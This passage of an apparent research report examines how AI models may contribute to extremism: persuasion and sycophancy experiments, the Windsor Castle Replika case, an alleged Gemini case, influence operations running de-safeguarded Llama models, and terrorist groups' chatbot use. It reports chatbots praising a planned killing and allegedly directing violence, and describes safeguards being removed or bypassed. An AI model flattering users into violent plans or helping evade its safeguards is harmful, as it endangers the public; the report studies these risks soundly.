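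In both studies the model was instructed to persuade. The closed-loop worry is about a model that merely agrees, and *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable one. Attitudes hardened mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the ISD test, where warmth and harmful content didn't go together.

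These experiments studied ordinary political attitudes, and becoming more certain about those is far from extremism. Changing someone's view also isn't harmful in itself. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats the distinction between beneficial and harmful influence as a central problem in measuring how models affect people's beliefs.

### Training a small model to persuade

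An open-weight model is usually smaller than the best hosted ones, so it matters whether larger models are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far each person's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

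Talking to a model moved opinions more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month, so these changes faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs had. Adapting the arguments to the individual's characteristics added less than one point, which weakens a common argument that personalisation will make models persuasive.

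Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and brought a small open-weight Llama model roughly to the level of GPT-4o. The most effective method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and the second model picked the one it rated highest. A person could therefore train a small downloaded model to be roughly as persuasive as a leading hosted model of 2024, at least on political issues.

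Extremist-trained models don't get this kind of training, because forum posts come with no record of whose minds they changed. In the experiment, persuasion came mostly from packing the conversation with facts and claims, which an archive like /pol/'s is poorly suited to teach. Making a persuasive extremist model would require measuring persuasion on many real people, which takes much more work than downloading an archive.

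A determined group could still combine the two. When every method that increased persuasion was used together, the strongest model shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, but that would be unlikely to deter an extremist.

These results probably overstate the effect outside an experiment, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about a topic somebody else chose. Many people would close the window if a stranger's program began to argue for expelling a minority. But most participants had only one conversation of a few minutes, and nobody has measured whether the effect would keep growing over a hundred conversations across several months or level off after the first few.

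### From changed beliefs to violence

Someone can move 16 points on housing policy, or even come to believe that a secret elite runs the world, without thinking of hurting anybody. Research on older media gives some idea of how much further there is to go. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) combined the available studies in *What Are the Effects of Different Elements of Media on Radicalization Outcomes?*

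In the reviewed experiments, exposure to media raised radical attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, though the true effect could have been zero. With an effect of that size, if one person were picked at random from the exposed group and one from the comparison group, the exposed person would have the more radical attitudes about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if exposure did nothing. The effect was somewhat larger for people with aggressive personalities.

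Surveys found stronger links than experiments did. People who saw or sought out radical content online tended to hold more radical attitudes and report more radical behaviour, with correlations between roughly 0.2 and 0.3. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. As with hate speech, part of the link must come from people who already held such views. The gap between the surveys and the experiments suggests that this part may be large, but it could also mean that years of chosen exposure have more effect than a few minutes in a laboratory.

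An earlier review led by Wolfowicz covered risk factors of every kind and found that the larger effects were among psychological traits and the ordinary predictors of crime. If that holds for chatbots, the same conversation would be harmless to nearly everyone but dangerous to a few people already close to violence. The effect on those few would not show up in an average across thousands of survey participants.

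No feasible experiment could directly measure the effect of chatbot use on extremist violence. If one person in a million commits an extremist attack in a given year and heavy chatbot use doubles that rate, researchers would need more than 20 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would also be unethical, because it could only detect an effect if some participants killed people. Evidence on whether chatbot use leads to violence therefore has to come from individual cases.

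### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, nineteen-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion he had created in the Replika app and regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said he meant to kill the Queen, it called the plan wise and said he could do it. In October 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years.

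Dukić and colleagues call the case paradigmatic. They argue that the chatbot's sustained affirmation turned a private fantasy into a belief system in which the planned killing was a moral act, although the chatbot didn't explicitly advocate terrorism. The timing doesn't fit this account very well. Chail signed up to Replika at the start of December 2021, about three weeks before the attack. Earlier that year he had applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, which prosecutors said was an attempt to get close to the royal family. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre by British troops. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic but found that his homicidal thoughts came before the psychosis.

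The app therefore didn't give him the idea. It may have strengthened his resolve in the final weeks, when some would-be attackers lose their nerve, but no one can tell whether he would have gone ahead without it. It may also have done harm by taking the place of a person, since a human girlfriend who heard this plan would very likely have argued with him or told somebody. Chail could confide in Replika without that risk, which is the part of the closed-loop mechanism that the case supports best.

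A later American case would be stronger evidence, if the allegations are true. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who used Google's Gemini to plan travel and help him write. The family alleges that Gemini began telling him it loved him, convinced him that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of conscious AI, and in September 2025 sent him to Miami airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he killed himself soon afterwards. Google said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models aren't perfect.

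The lawsuit gives only one side's account, and that side has an interest in blaming the chatbot. If that account is accurate, the conversation gave both the idea and the encouragement to a man who had no known plan beforehand. His delusion was about robots and surveillance and involved no extremist programme, so the case is closer to a mental health emergency than to radicalisation in the usual sense.

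GNET calls radicalisation by chatbot "exceedingly rare", but still far more likely than someone harming another person because of the film *Taxi Driver*, which helped inspire the man who shot Ronald Reagan. A handful of cases among more than a billion users supports the claim that it is rare. But no one can calculate a rate from these cases, because most conversations are private and investigators have only recently begun to look at them.

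Nobody had trained Replika or Gemini to be extremist. Chail's grievance combined a colonial massacre with a fantasy from *Star Wars*, and training on a forum archive would not have prepared a model for that. A general model could go along with it because it goes along with almost anything. A model trained on extremist writing would have tended to steer the conversation towards the forum's enemies, which might have bored him. Such a model would suit a user whose grievance already matched the forum's, and he could run it on his own computer, where no company could notice or interrupt the conversation.

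## Influence operations and fake public opinion

An influence operation passes off a government's or a paying client's message as news or as the opinion of ordinary people, so it depends on the audience not knowing who is speaking. Language models have made the writing cheaper, and there is good evidence that one Russian network runs its own models so that nobody can cut off its access. But researchers haven't reported an operation that used a model trained on extremist writing, and producing text is only a small part of running an operation.

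### How an operation works

In May 2025, the French government's defence and security secretariat, SGDSN, published an unusually detailed analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, a Russian group that invents scandals about foreign politicians. Thirty-five of the operations targeted Ukraine and its leaders, and the rest targeted Western governments, election candidates or Russian dissidents.

Each operation starts with a story and someone to tell it. For example, "Jules Vincent" was supposedly a freelance journalist who wrote about the environment. His account on X posted about ecology for nearly two weeks before he released a video accusing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of planning to bury toxic waste. In 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a throwaway account like his. In others, the operators used one of their own fake news sites or an influencer, who was probably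 paid.

The operators then launder the story by placing it with an outlet that has no visible link to Russia. They did this in at least half the operations, mostly through news sites in Africa and the Middle East. One South African outlet admitted receiving about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. Influencers, fake sites and hired accounts then spread the story and cite the article as their source. The owner of one American account admitted taking $100 for a post. At least 194 fake users also repeated the group's stories in the comments under articles on sites such as Fox News and the *Daily Mail*.

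If an influence operation works, real people start spreading its stories themselves. Members of the US Congress, for example, repeated a false story that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million.

### The work a model can take over

A text model can write the persona's posts, the laundered article, the filler on the fake sites and the comments, but it can't supply old accounts, cooperative editors or money for influencers.

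The usual benchmark for the labour involved is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, it had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is two or three items per person. Either the count leaves out most of the short comments, or the staff spent most of their time on work other than writing. In both cases, it would be a mistake to assume a model could replace all 400.

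Cheaper writing lets smaller firms sell influence operations. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios, for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to do so.

A model can also disguise repetition. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have met it before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. Identical posts are easy to catch, however. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), an investigation by a research group that tracks online manipulation, scored each word in a post by how distinctive it was:

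**weight = frequency in the post × log(all posts / posts containing the word)**

It then compared posts by their weighted words, scoring each pair from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical), and treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of coordination. A model could write a thousand versions of a message that all stay below that threshold, yet the most connected accounts in the Armenian campaigns were still posting near-identical messages in 2026. The test might have missed accounts that paraphrased, but the people running at least part of the network apparently didn't think even this easy use of a model was worth the effort.

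### How persuasive machine-written propaganda is

The first good measurement used GPT-3, which is now very old. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 then wrote three new versions of each article. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main points, with or without first reading an article.

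| What people had read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with prompts improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, with improved prompts and the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3 nearly matched the human propagandists without fine-tuning. The last figure overstates its performance, because the researchers used the same survey results to identify the best articles, some of which probably scored highest by luck. The large increase from 24.4% also calls for caution, because the claims concerned matters few people have a view on, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and participants answered soon after reading the only article they had been given. Goldstein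 told Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

DC Weekly, part of a Russian campaign, posed as an American news site and helped spread the yacht story. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan sites. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles still contained the model's instructions, including one to be cynical about NATO and the US government. The model also scored stories for importance, probably to help choose which ones to run.

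Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. The range of topics also widened. They measured it by entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about half.

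They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older set was slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

The rise in output is hard to interpret. Copying and pasting already took almost no effort, so the model can't have saved much writing. It mainly disguised the copying and gave ordinary news reports the slant the operators wanted, so they could use many more sources. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out other changes at the same time, such as in the number of staff. The result on persuasion is stronger, but it doesn't show how many people would have found these articles on their own.

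### From a hosted model to a private server

The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and similar sites appeared within months. They belong to CopyCop, a network run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. SGDSN counts more than 290 CopyCop sites, which mostly contain press articles reworded by AI. Storm-1516 uses them to publish and spread its stories.

When influence operators use a hosted model, the company that runs it can detect and stop them. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped four China-linked operations that used ChatGPT between March and June 2025. Operators can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model privately, where no company can see or stop the use.

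The best official evidence that an influence operator has hosted its own generative AI tools is a sanctions notice from the US Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. It states that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting services that would block its activity. It also states that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites. The notice doesn't include the intelligence behind these statements or name the models.

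*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, is the main source on which models CopyCop uses. It concludes that CopyCop probably uses versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. Dougan had mentioned such a version at a public event in Moscow, and in a French television interview he showed code for running models locally. One CopyCop article also contained leftover model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, which is close to the cutoff for a small Llama 3 model. This evidence makes it very likely that CopyCop uses a private Llama model. The identification of particular versions is closer to a guess, since Recorded Future picked the two most popular ones that fitted the evidence.

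The quality of CopyCop's articles may have suffered because it ran its own model with the safeguards removed. Several articles included the model's confused replies to its instructions, and Recorded Future suggests that removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions. However, DC Weekly had published similar replies when it used OpenAI's model, so careless editing is at least part of the explanation.

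These models have had their safeguards removed, but nothing suggests that anyone trained them on extremist text. In January 2025, however, Dougan complained that no existing model was very good at amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune one. Recorded Future doesn't show that he ever fine-tuned a model this way. TASS reports aren't extremist propaganda, but the same technique would be used to train a model on extremist text. His complaint suggests that some operators see a use for fine-tuning to change a model's outlook, even when they already have one that follows their instructions.

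### When training on extremist text would help

Training on extremist writing is most useful for imitating a hostile crowd, as GPT-4chan's bots did on /pol/. An operator might want to do the same on another fringe forum, or to send a journalist several hundred abusive replies that seem to come from different people.

Most of the work in the Russian campaigns requires writing that doesn't sound extremist. A fake local newspaper has to sound like a local newspaper, and a supposed whistle-blower has to sound frightened and sincere. A model trained on racist forum posts would do both badly. Operators also need to write in many languages. Recorded Future found CopyCop sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and fine-tuning a model on an English-language forum would be unlikely to improve its writing in those languages.

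Influence operations can sometimes fake public hostility with a mainstream chatbot rather than a specially trained model. In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments criticising a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had received a backlash.

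ChatGPT would probably have refused to write slurs or threats, but a model with its safeguards removed could write them if it had a few real posts to copy. Extremist training adds a consistent voice across thousands of posts from a small, cheap model. That consistency is also a weakness, because a fake public is only convincing if its members disagree about details, write differently and sometimes discuss unrelated subjects such as football. The Middlebury model trained on manifestos, for example, couldn't easily write anything else.

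### The case that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that better and cheaper text doesn't remove the main obstacles to reaching people with misinformation. False stories are already abundant and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people reads most of them, and those people have no trouble finding more. Reaching everyone else is much harder than writing the stories, and AI doesn't make it much easier.

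They also point out that AI can help reliable news. Misleading content is so rare by comparison that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh it. That is a demanding test of harm, since a false story can damage someone long before false stories outnumber true ones. They add that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

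Persuading people is difficult even for those who can reach them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collect the evidence from election campaigns. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, and the effect was tiny. Simon and Altay conclude that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more.

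The survey in which one article nearly doubled agreement measured something different, so it does not necessarily conflict with these results. It is fairly easy to give people a belief about a subject they have never considered, but much harder to change their vote, because they have known the parties for years and hear from both sides. A covert operation should therefore do best with a new accusation about a little-known person or country, and worst with a familiar presidential candidate.

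Company reports on the operations they shut down also suggest limited reach. The Breakout Scale, which is commonly used to rate such operations, runs from level one, where posts stay within one community on one platform, to level six, where an operation provokes a change of policy or a call for violence. In May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations that had used its models, none of them above level two. Some operations spread further. Recorded Future usually rates CopyCop's stories at level three or four, and has rated at least one at five. Even so, Recorded Future (2024) judged that the network's many AI-written articles were unlikely to affect the US election as much as its individually made stories. Of 35 American-themed sites it found the following year, 29 had never carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media.

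*On the same page?* (Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 92 European academics, fact-checkers and journalists who work on disinformation. Ninety per cent expected AI to cause confusion about what is real, and 69% expected it to undermine democratic debate, but most also agreed that the concern is part of a moral panic about new technology. The survey collected informed opinion and did not measure any effect.

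### Hidden operations and small effects

Skilled operators are harder to catch, which can make them seem rarer than they are. Suppose there are 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilled ones, and investigators expose half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. The public record would then contain 40 clumsy operations and two skilled ones, so skilled operations would make up about 5% of the record instead of 20%. An AI company's reports also cover only operations that used the company's own service, so they miss operators who run an open-weight model on a private server.

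An operation that influences millions of people needs posts that millions see, and researchers can see those posts too. Undetected operations are therefore more likely to be small and aimed at a particular town, profession or diaspora. An exposed operation isn't necessarily incompetent. Investigators have documented Storm-1516 for years, and it still gets millions of views.

Small effects can also matter in a close election:

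**change in margin = 2 × voters × share reached × net share who switch**

The factor of two accounts for each switch taking a vote from one side and giving it to the other. If an operation reaches 5% of a million voters and one in 200 of those switches, the margin moves by 500 votes. That would change the result only if the margin were under 0.05 percentage points, and one in 200 is a high estimate given the field experiments. Elections that close do happen, but almost any other factor, such as the weather, could also have decided them.

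An influence operation can have large consequences without changing many votes. Recorded Future notes that Romania cancelled its presidential election in December 2024 after fears of Russian interference. Those fears were enough to force a new election, regardless of how much the interference had affected voters.

Fake hostility can also drive people out of a debate. If several hundred accounts abuse every member of a minority who speaks at a public consultation, some will stop speaking, and officials will hear less from that minority. This harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone, so the evidence of weak persuasion doesn't count against it. An extremist-trained model would also be better suited to this kind of operation than to any other. SGDSN and DFRLab counted posts and views but didn't study whether targets withdrew, so the size of this effect in real operations is unknown.

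### Measured cases from 2026

The best-measured recent case is Storm-1516's campaign against Armenia before the country's parliamentary election in June 2026. DFRLab examined 45 false stories spread on X over the preceding year, most of them meant to discredit the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and measured the audience for 15 of them. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft has counted the group's AI-generated videos. Researchers at Clemson University studied the accounts that spread the group's stories before Hungary's 2026 election.

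| Case | Reach | Belief | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 15 stories | 149.5 million views of 475 posts | Not measured | 175,781 interactions with posts; votes not measured |
| Hungary | Marketing accounts, probably paid, spread the stories; DFRLab gives no total | Not measured | Not measured |
| AI videos, January to March | More than 1,000 made; no audience figure | Not measured | Not measured |

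Armenia has about three million people, so most of the views in the Armenian case must have come from abroad or from repeat views by the same people. English posts made up 91% of the total, and Armenian appeared in the campaigns for only two of the 15 stories. DFRLab concludes that the main aim was to shape how outsiders saw Armenia. The posts drew only one interaction for every 850 views, which suggests that most people scrolled past.

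A separate group of 18 Armenian-language websites did address Armenians. Fifteen of them published the same image within about 45 minutes on 13 May, with an article accusing Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". DFRLab shows convincingly that someone coordinated these sites, but gives no readership figures.

Some text on the operation's other sites was probably machine-generated. Articles in fluent Armenian contained untranslated Russian words, some with correct Armenian endings, and one also had fragments of English and Chinese. Multilingual language models sometimes insert stray Chinese, which a human translating from Russian would be unlikely to do. DFRLab suspects automatic translation but can't confirm it or identify the system.

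The network spread its stories mostly by conventional means. Its most active account on X had published over 373,000 posts since May 2023, and nearly 94% of the 2026 posts that DFRLab checked were reposts. Established Turkish news outlets with real readers were the first to report more than half of the false stories that DFRLab analysed, and the network's accounts then cited their articles as independent confirmation. DFRLab didn't establish that those outlets knowingly took part. It reports that French investigators and ISD have seen Storm-1516 move away from fake sites full of AI text and towards placing stories in genuine foreign media, which suggests that a shortage of text was not the group's main problem.

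## Which models violent extremists use

When the AI tool used in an attack or plot is publicly known, it is usually a mainstream chatbot such as ChatGPT. Extremists have also altered models and tried to build their own since at least 2023, but no published account seems to link one of those models to an act of violence. General models may be more useful to attackers, and investigators may often miss what people run on their own computers.

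### Models that extremists altered or built

Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023 and restricted it to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on 4chan. Users exchanged tutorials for running and altering it, as Siegel (2023) describes in *‘RedPilled AI’*. Within two weeks, some had versions that repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others created characters, such as a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, to ridicule people they despised. They made some of these characters with the companion app Character.ai.

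Siegel couldn't establish how the users had altered LLaMA. A racist answer in a screenshot could come from fine-tuning on forum posts or from a character description in the prompt. The original LLaMA had little or no training in refusing requests, so it would probably have continued a racist conversation without any alteration. A downloaded model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again, so such bots don't get better at producing violent content just because people use them more, although Siegel expects them to.

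*Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) provides the best evidence that extremists adopted a model trained on extremist writing. Koblentz-Stenzler's team monitored Gab, 4chan, 8chan and several far-right publications between April and July 2023. Some technically skilled users were fine-tuning open models. Others shared ready-made ones, including GPT-4chan, which spread widely because it was easy to use and had no safeguards. Hugging Face had blocked downloads of GPT-4chan the year before, so people must have been sharing copies. The team recorded users' enthusiasm for the model and their sharing of it, but not what anyone did with it.

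Far-right users of the same forums believed in "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless its makers censor it. Someone who believes this has little reason to train a model on propaganda, since removing the censorship should be enough. The idea came from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users of /pol/ fed it offensive messages until it denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 16 hours. Tay's Law is wrong, since GPT-3, for example, gave answers supporting QAnon only when researchers prompted it to.

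Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, complained in January 2023 that every language model he had worked with had a liberal and "globalist" slant. Gab now offers Arya, the chatbot that reinforced harmful views in most of its replies in ISD's test. Nobody outside Gab seems to know whether the company fine-tuned Arya or only gave it instructions. But people can use Arya without any technical skill, which probably matters more for its reach.

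FuehrerLLM is the most explicitly ideological project and the least developed. Sarah Womer, an analyst of publicly available intelligence, described it on LinkedIn in February 2026 as an attempt at a language model dedicated to Nazism. According to Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), the plan includes a gaming environment, cryptocurrency funding, and recruitment in the United States, Germany and Argentina. An account on X is presented as run by "FuehrerAI", but anyone could set up such an account by telling a general model to play a Nazi, so its posts don't prove that a specially trained model exists. Small Wars Journal reasonably calls the project a warning sign, but the route it describes from game to recruitment is still a plan, with no known recruits.

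| System | Maker | Source of its outlook | Public weights | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber | Fine-tuning on /pol/ | Yes, in copies | Far-right users shared it in 2023 |
| Altered LLaMA models | Anonymous 4chan users | Fine-tuning in some cases, unknown in others | Yes, for some | Screenshots of conversations |
| Arya | Gab | Fine-tuning, instructions or both | No | A working public service; audience unknown |
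| FuehrerLLM | Unidentified | Unknown; it may not have been trained | None known | One X account that claims to run on it |

None of these is clearly a "terrorist chatbot", meaning one that a terrorist group built to recruit people. In December 2025, Allen found little evidence that any existed, although criminals had already made chatbots for fraud and hacking. Jonathan Hall, then the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, had tried to find out how easy it was to make one. On Character.ai he talked to a persona described as a senior Islamic State commander, which praised the group and tried to recruit him. Its creator seems to have meant it as satire or provocation. Allen talked to a persona based on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola that recommended joining an Australian neo-Nazi network, but there was no evidence that an extremist had made that one either.

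FBI director Kash Patel told a Senate committee in September 2025 that people in nihilistic violent networks were releasing chatbots because these worked faster than humans. In *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025), Allen advises caution about this claim, because the FBI had published nothing about the investigations and it was unclear whom Patel counted as a nihilistic extremist.

### The demand for models that don't refuse

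Violent groups have shown more interest in general-purpose models without safeguards than in models that share their ideology. Rinaldo Nazzaro founded The Base, a neo-Nazi group that Canada lists as a terrorist organisation. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* describes posts in which he recommended a particular model to followers who needed information from "totally uncensored AI". He warned them that it wasn't a chatbot and couldn't hold a conversation. That sounds like a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to chat or to refuse requests.

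Nazzaro's posts got little engagement, and 404 Media found no evidence that his followers used the model. His choice is still informative, since he is a neo-Nazi leader with committed followers and he recommended the model as a tool for obtaining information. Its politics didn't matter to him because his followers already had firm political views.

*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that Islamic State supporters on the messaging service Rocket.Chat also discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them, so they had presumably made little progress. Neves also found Telegram channels that teach jihadists about AI. Sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has authority over them, were splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, Neves found. They have also promoted a specialised legal chatbot, so a movement can want both a general assistant and one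 that reflects its views.

Neves judges extremists to be well behind cybercriminals, whose experience suggests that a special model often isn't necessary. A small group of fairly unskilled hackers got round the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT and used them to help steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. Extremists don't always get past safeguards so easily. Koblentz-Stenzler describes networks of automated accounts that posted nationalist and hateful messages in 2023, along with large numbers of polite refusals copied from a chatbot. Whoever ran the accounts was using a mainstream model and hadn't checked its output.

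Some violent networks have AI tools built for crime. Neves documents sellers in online networks devoted to extortion and violence who advertise an assistant that searches databases for victims, and another product for exposing someone's private details in seconds. The sellers belong to the same networks as their customers. These tools could hurt people without being trained on extremist writing, because buyers use them to find personal information such as addresses.

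### The tools in known attacks

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps the largest published count of violent cases. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so some of the attackers may have had no extremist aims. "Linked" means only that the attacker used AI, not that the victims would otherwise be alive. AI's help would account for about seven deaths if one in ten depended on it, and for none if the attackers would have found the same information with a search engine.

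Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova select cases more narrowly in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute. They count at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. They analyse twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part, leaving out propaganda and looking at operational use, such as preparing an attack. Because they chose the plots for their use of chatbots, the set can't show what share of all plots involve AI or whether plots with AI succeed more often than plots without it.

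Public information about individual cases varies a lot:

| Case | Tool | Evidence that it changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Replika | It encouraged an attacker who already had homicidal thoughts; nobody was hurt |
| Boko Haram, from 2023 | ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and others | Former fighters credit AI with better tactics and weapons |
| Jihadist plot by a 17-year-old, France | ChatGPT, allegedly | The plot failed; the suspect says the chatbot helped to radicalise him |
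| Red Fort explosion, New Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | The group used it for research beforehand; whether it needed to is unknown |
| Suspected school plot, Montreal, August 2026 | Not public | Police arrested the suspect before any attack |

The New Delhi case is the most serious attack in the table. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT, a mainstream chatbot, to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion. To show that ChatGPT made the attack possible or deadlier, an investigator would also need to know what the cell could already do, for example whether it had tried and failed before using the chatbot.

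Allen lists five more cases from 2025: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a Finnish school, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He doesn't name the tool used in each. AI can't have added much to the knife attackers' technical ability, since almost anyone can use a knife. It might have helped them choose a time, write a manifesto or feel more certain, but those effects are even harder to prove. A chatbot could plausibly make more difference to a bombing, where a beginner can easily fail.

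### Boko Haram

The strongest evidence that AI has changed what a violent group does comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in the country's north-east. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is now the Islamic State West Africa Province. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* calls her research the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation adopted AI.

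Her interviewees said the factions routinely used AI to plan operations, keep them secret, troubleshoot weapons and review missions afterwards. The factions had specialised units for this and trained other members. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools, and quotes a former member who spoke or typed questions and got detailed answers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the former member's account fits someone using an ordinary app. Users had bypassed some of the safeguards.

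According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, a former fighter recalled that analysis with AI taught the group to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of men. If this is accurate, the change probably affected who lived and died. But the fighter's account doesn't establish that AI caused the change, since an army that keeps losing men in large assaults may well change its approach without a chatbot.

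The advice could also be disastrous. The Islamic State faction wanted its men to jump trenches on motorcycles, as riders had done in a film, and used AI to work out how. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Reports of AI-assisted terrorism rarely count such failures, because plans that kill only the people behind them seldom lead to a trial or news coverage. These failures reduce the average benefit of using AI, though an organisation with hundreds of fighters can survive the losses and keep the advice that works.

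Juelich (2026) interviewed people who had left an armed group in summer 2025 and early 2026 for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier. As is common in such interviews, they may exaggerate, misremember, or repeat what others told them about units they never served in. Some may say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot. Juelich spoke to them more than once on average, which gave her a chance to catch inconsistencies, and several of the stories are unlikely to be boasts because they make the group look foolish.

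None of these accounts involves a model trained on jihadist writing. Boko Haram has its own preachers and propaganda, and an insurgent who wants to know how to operate a captured weapon doesn't need religious teaching.

### How readily general models help

Tests can show how much help attackers might have got from models they didn't use. Tech Against Terrorism published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI and graded the responses. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up.

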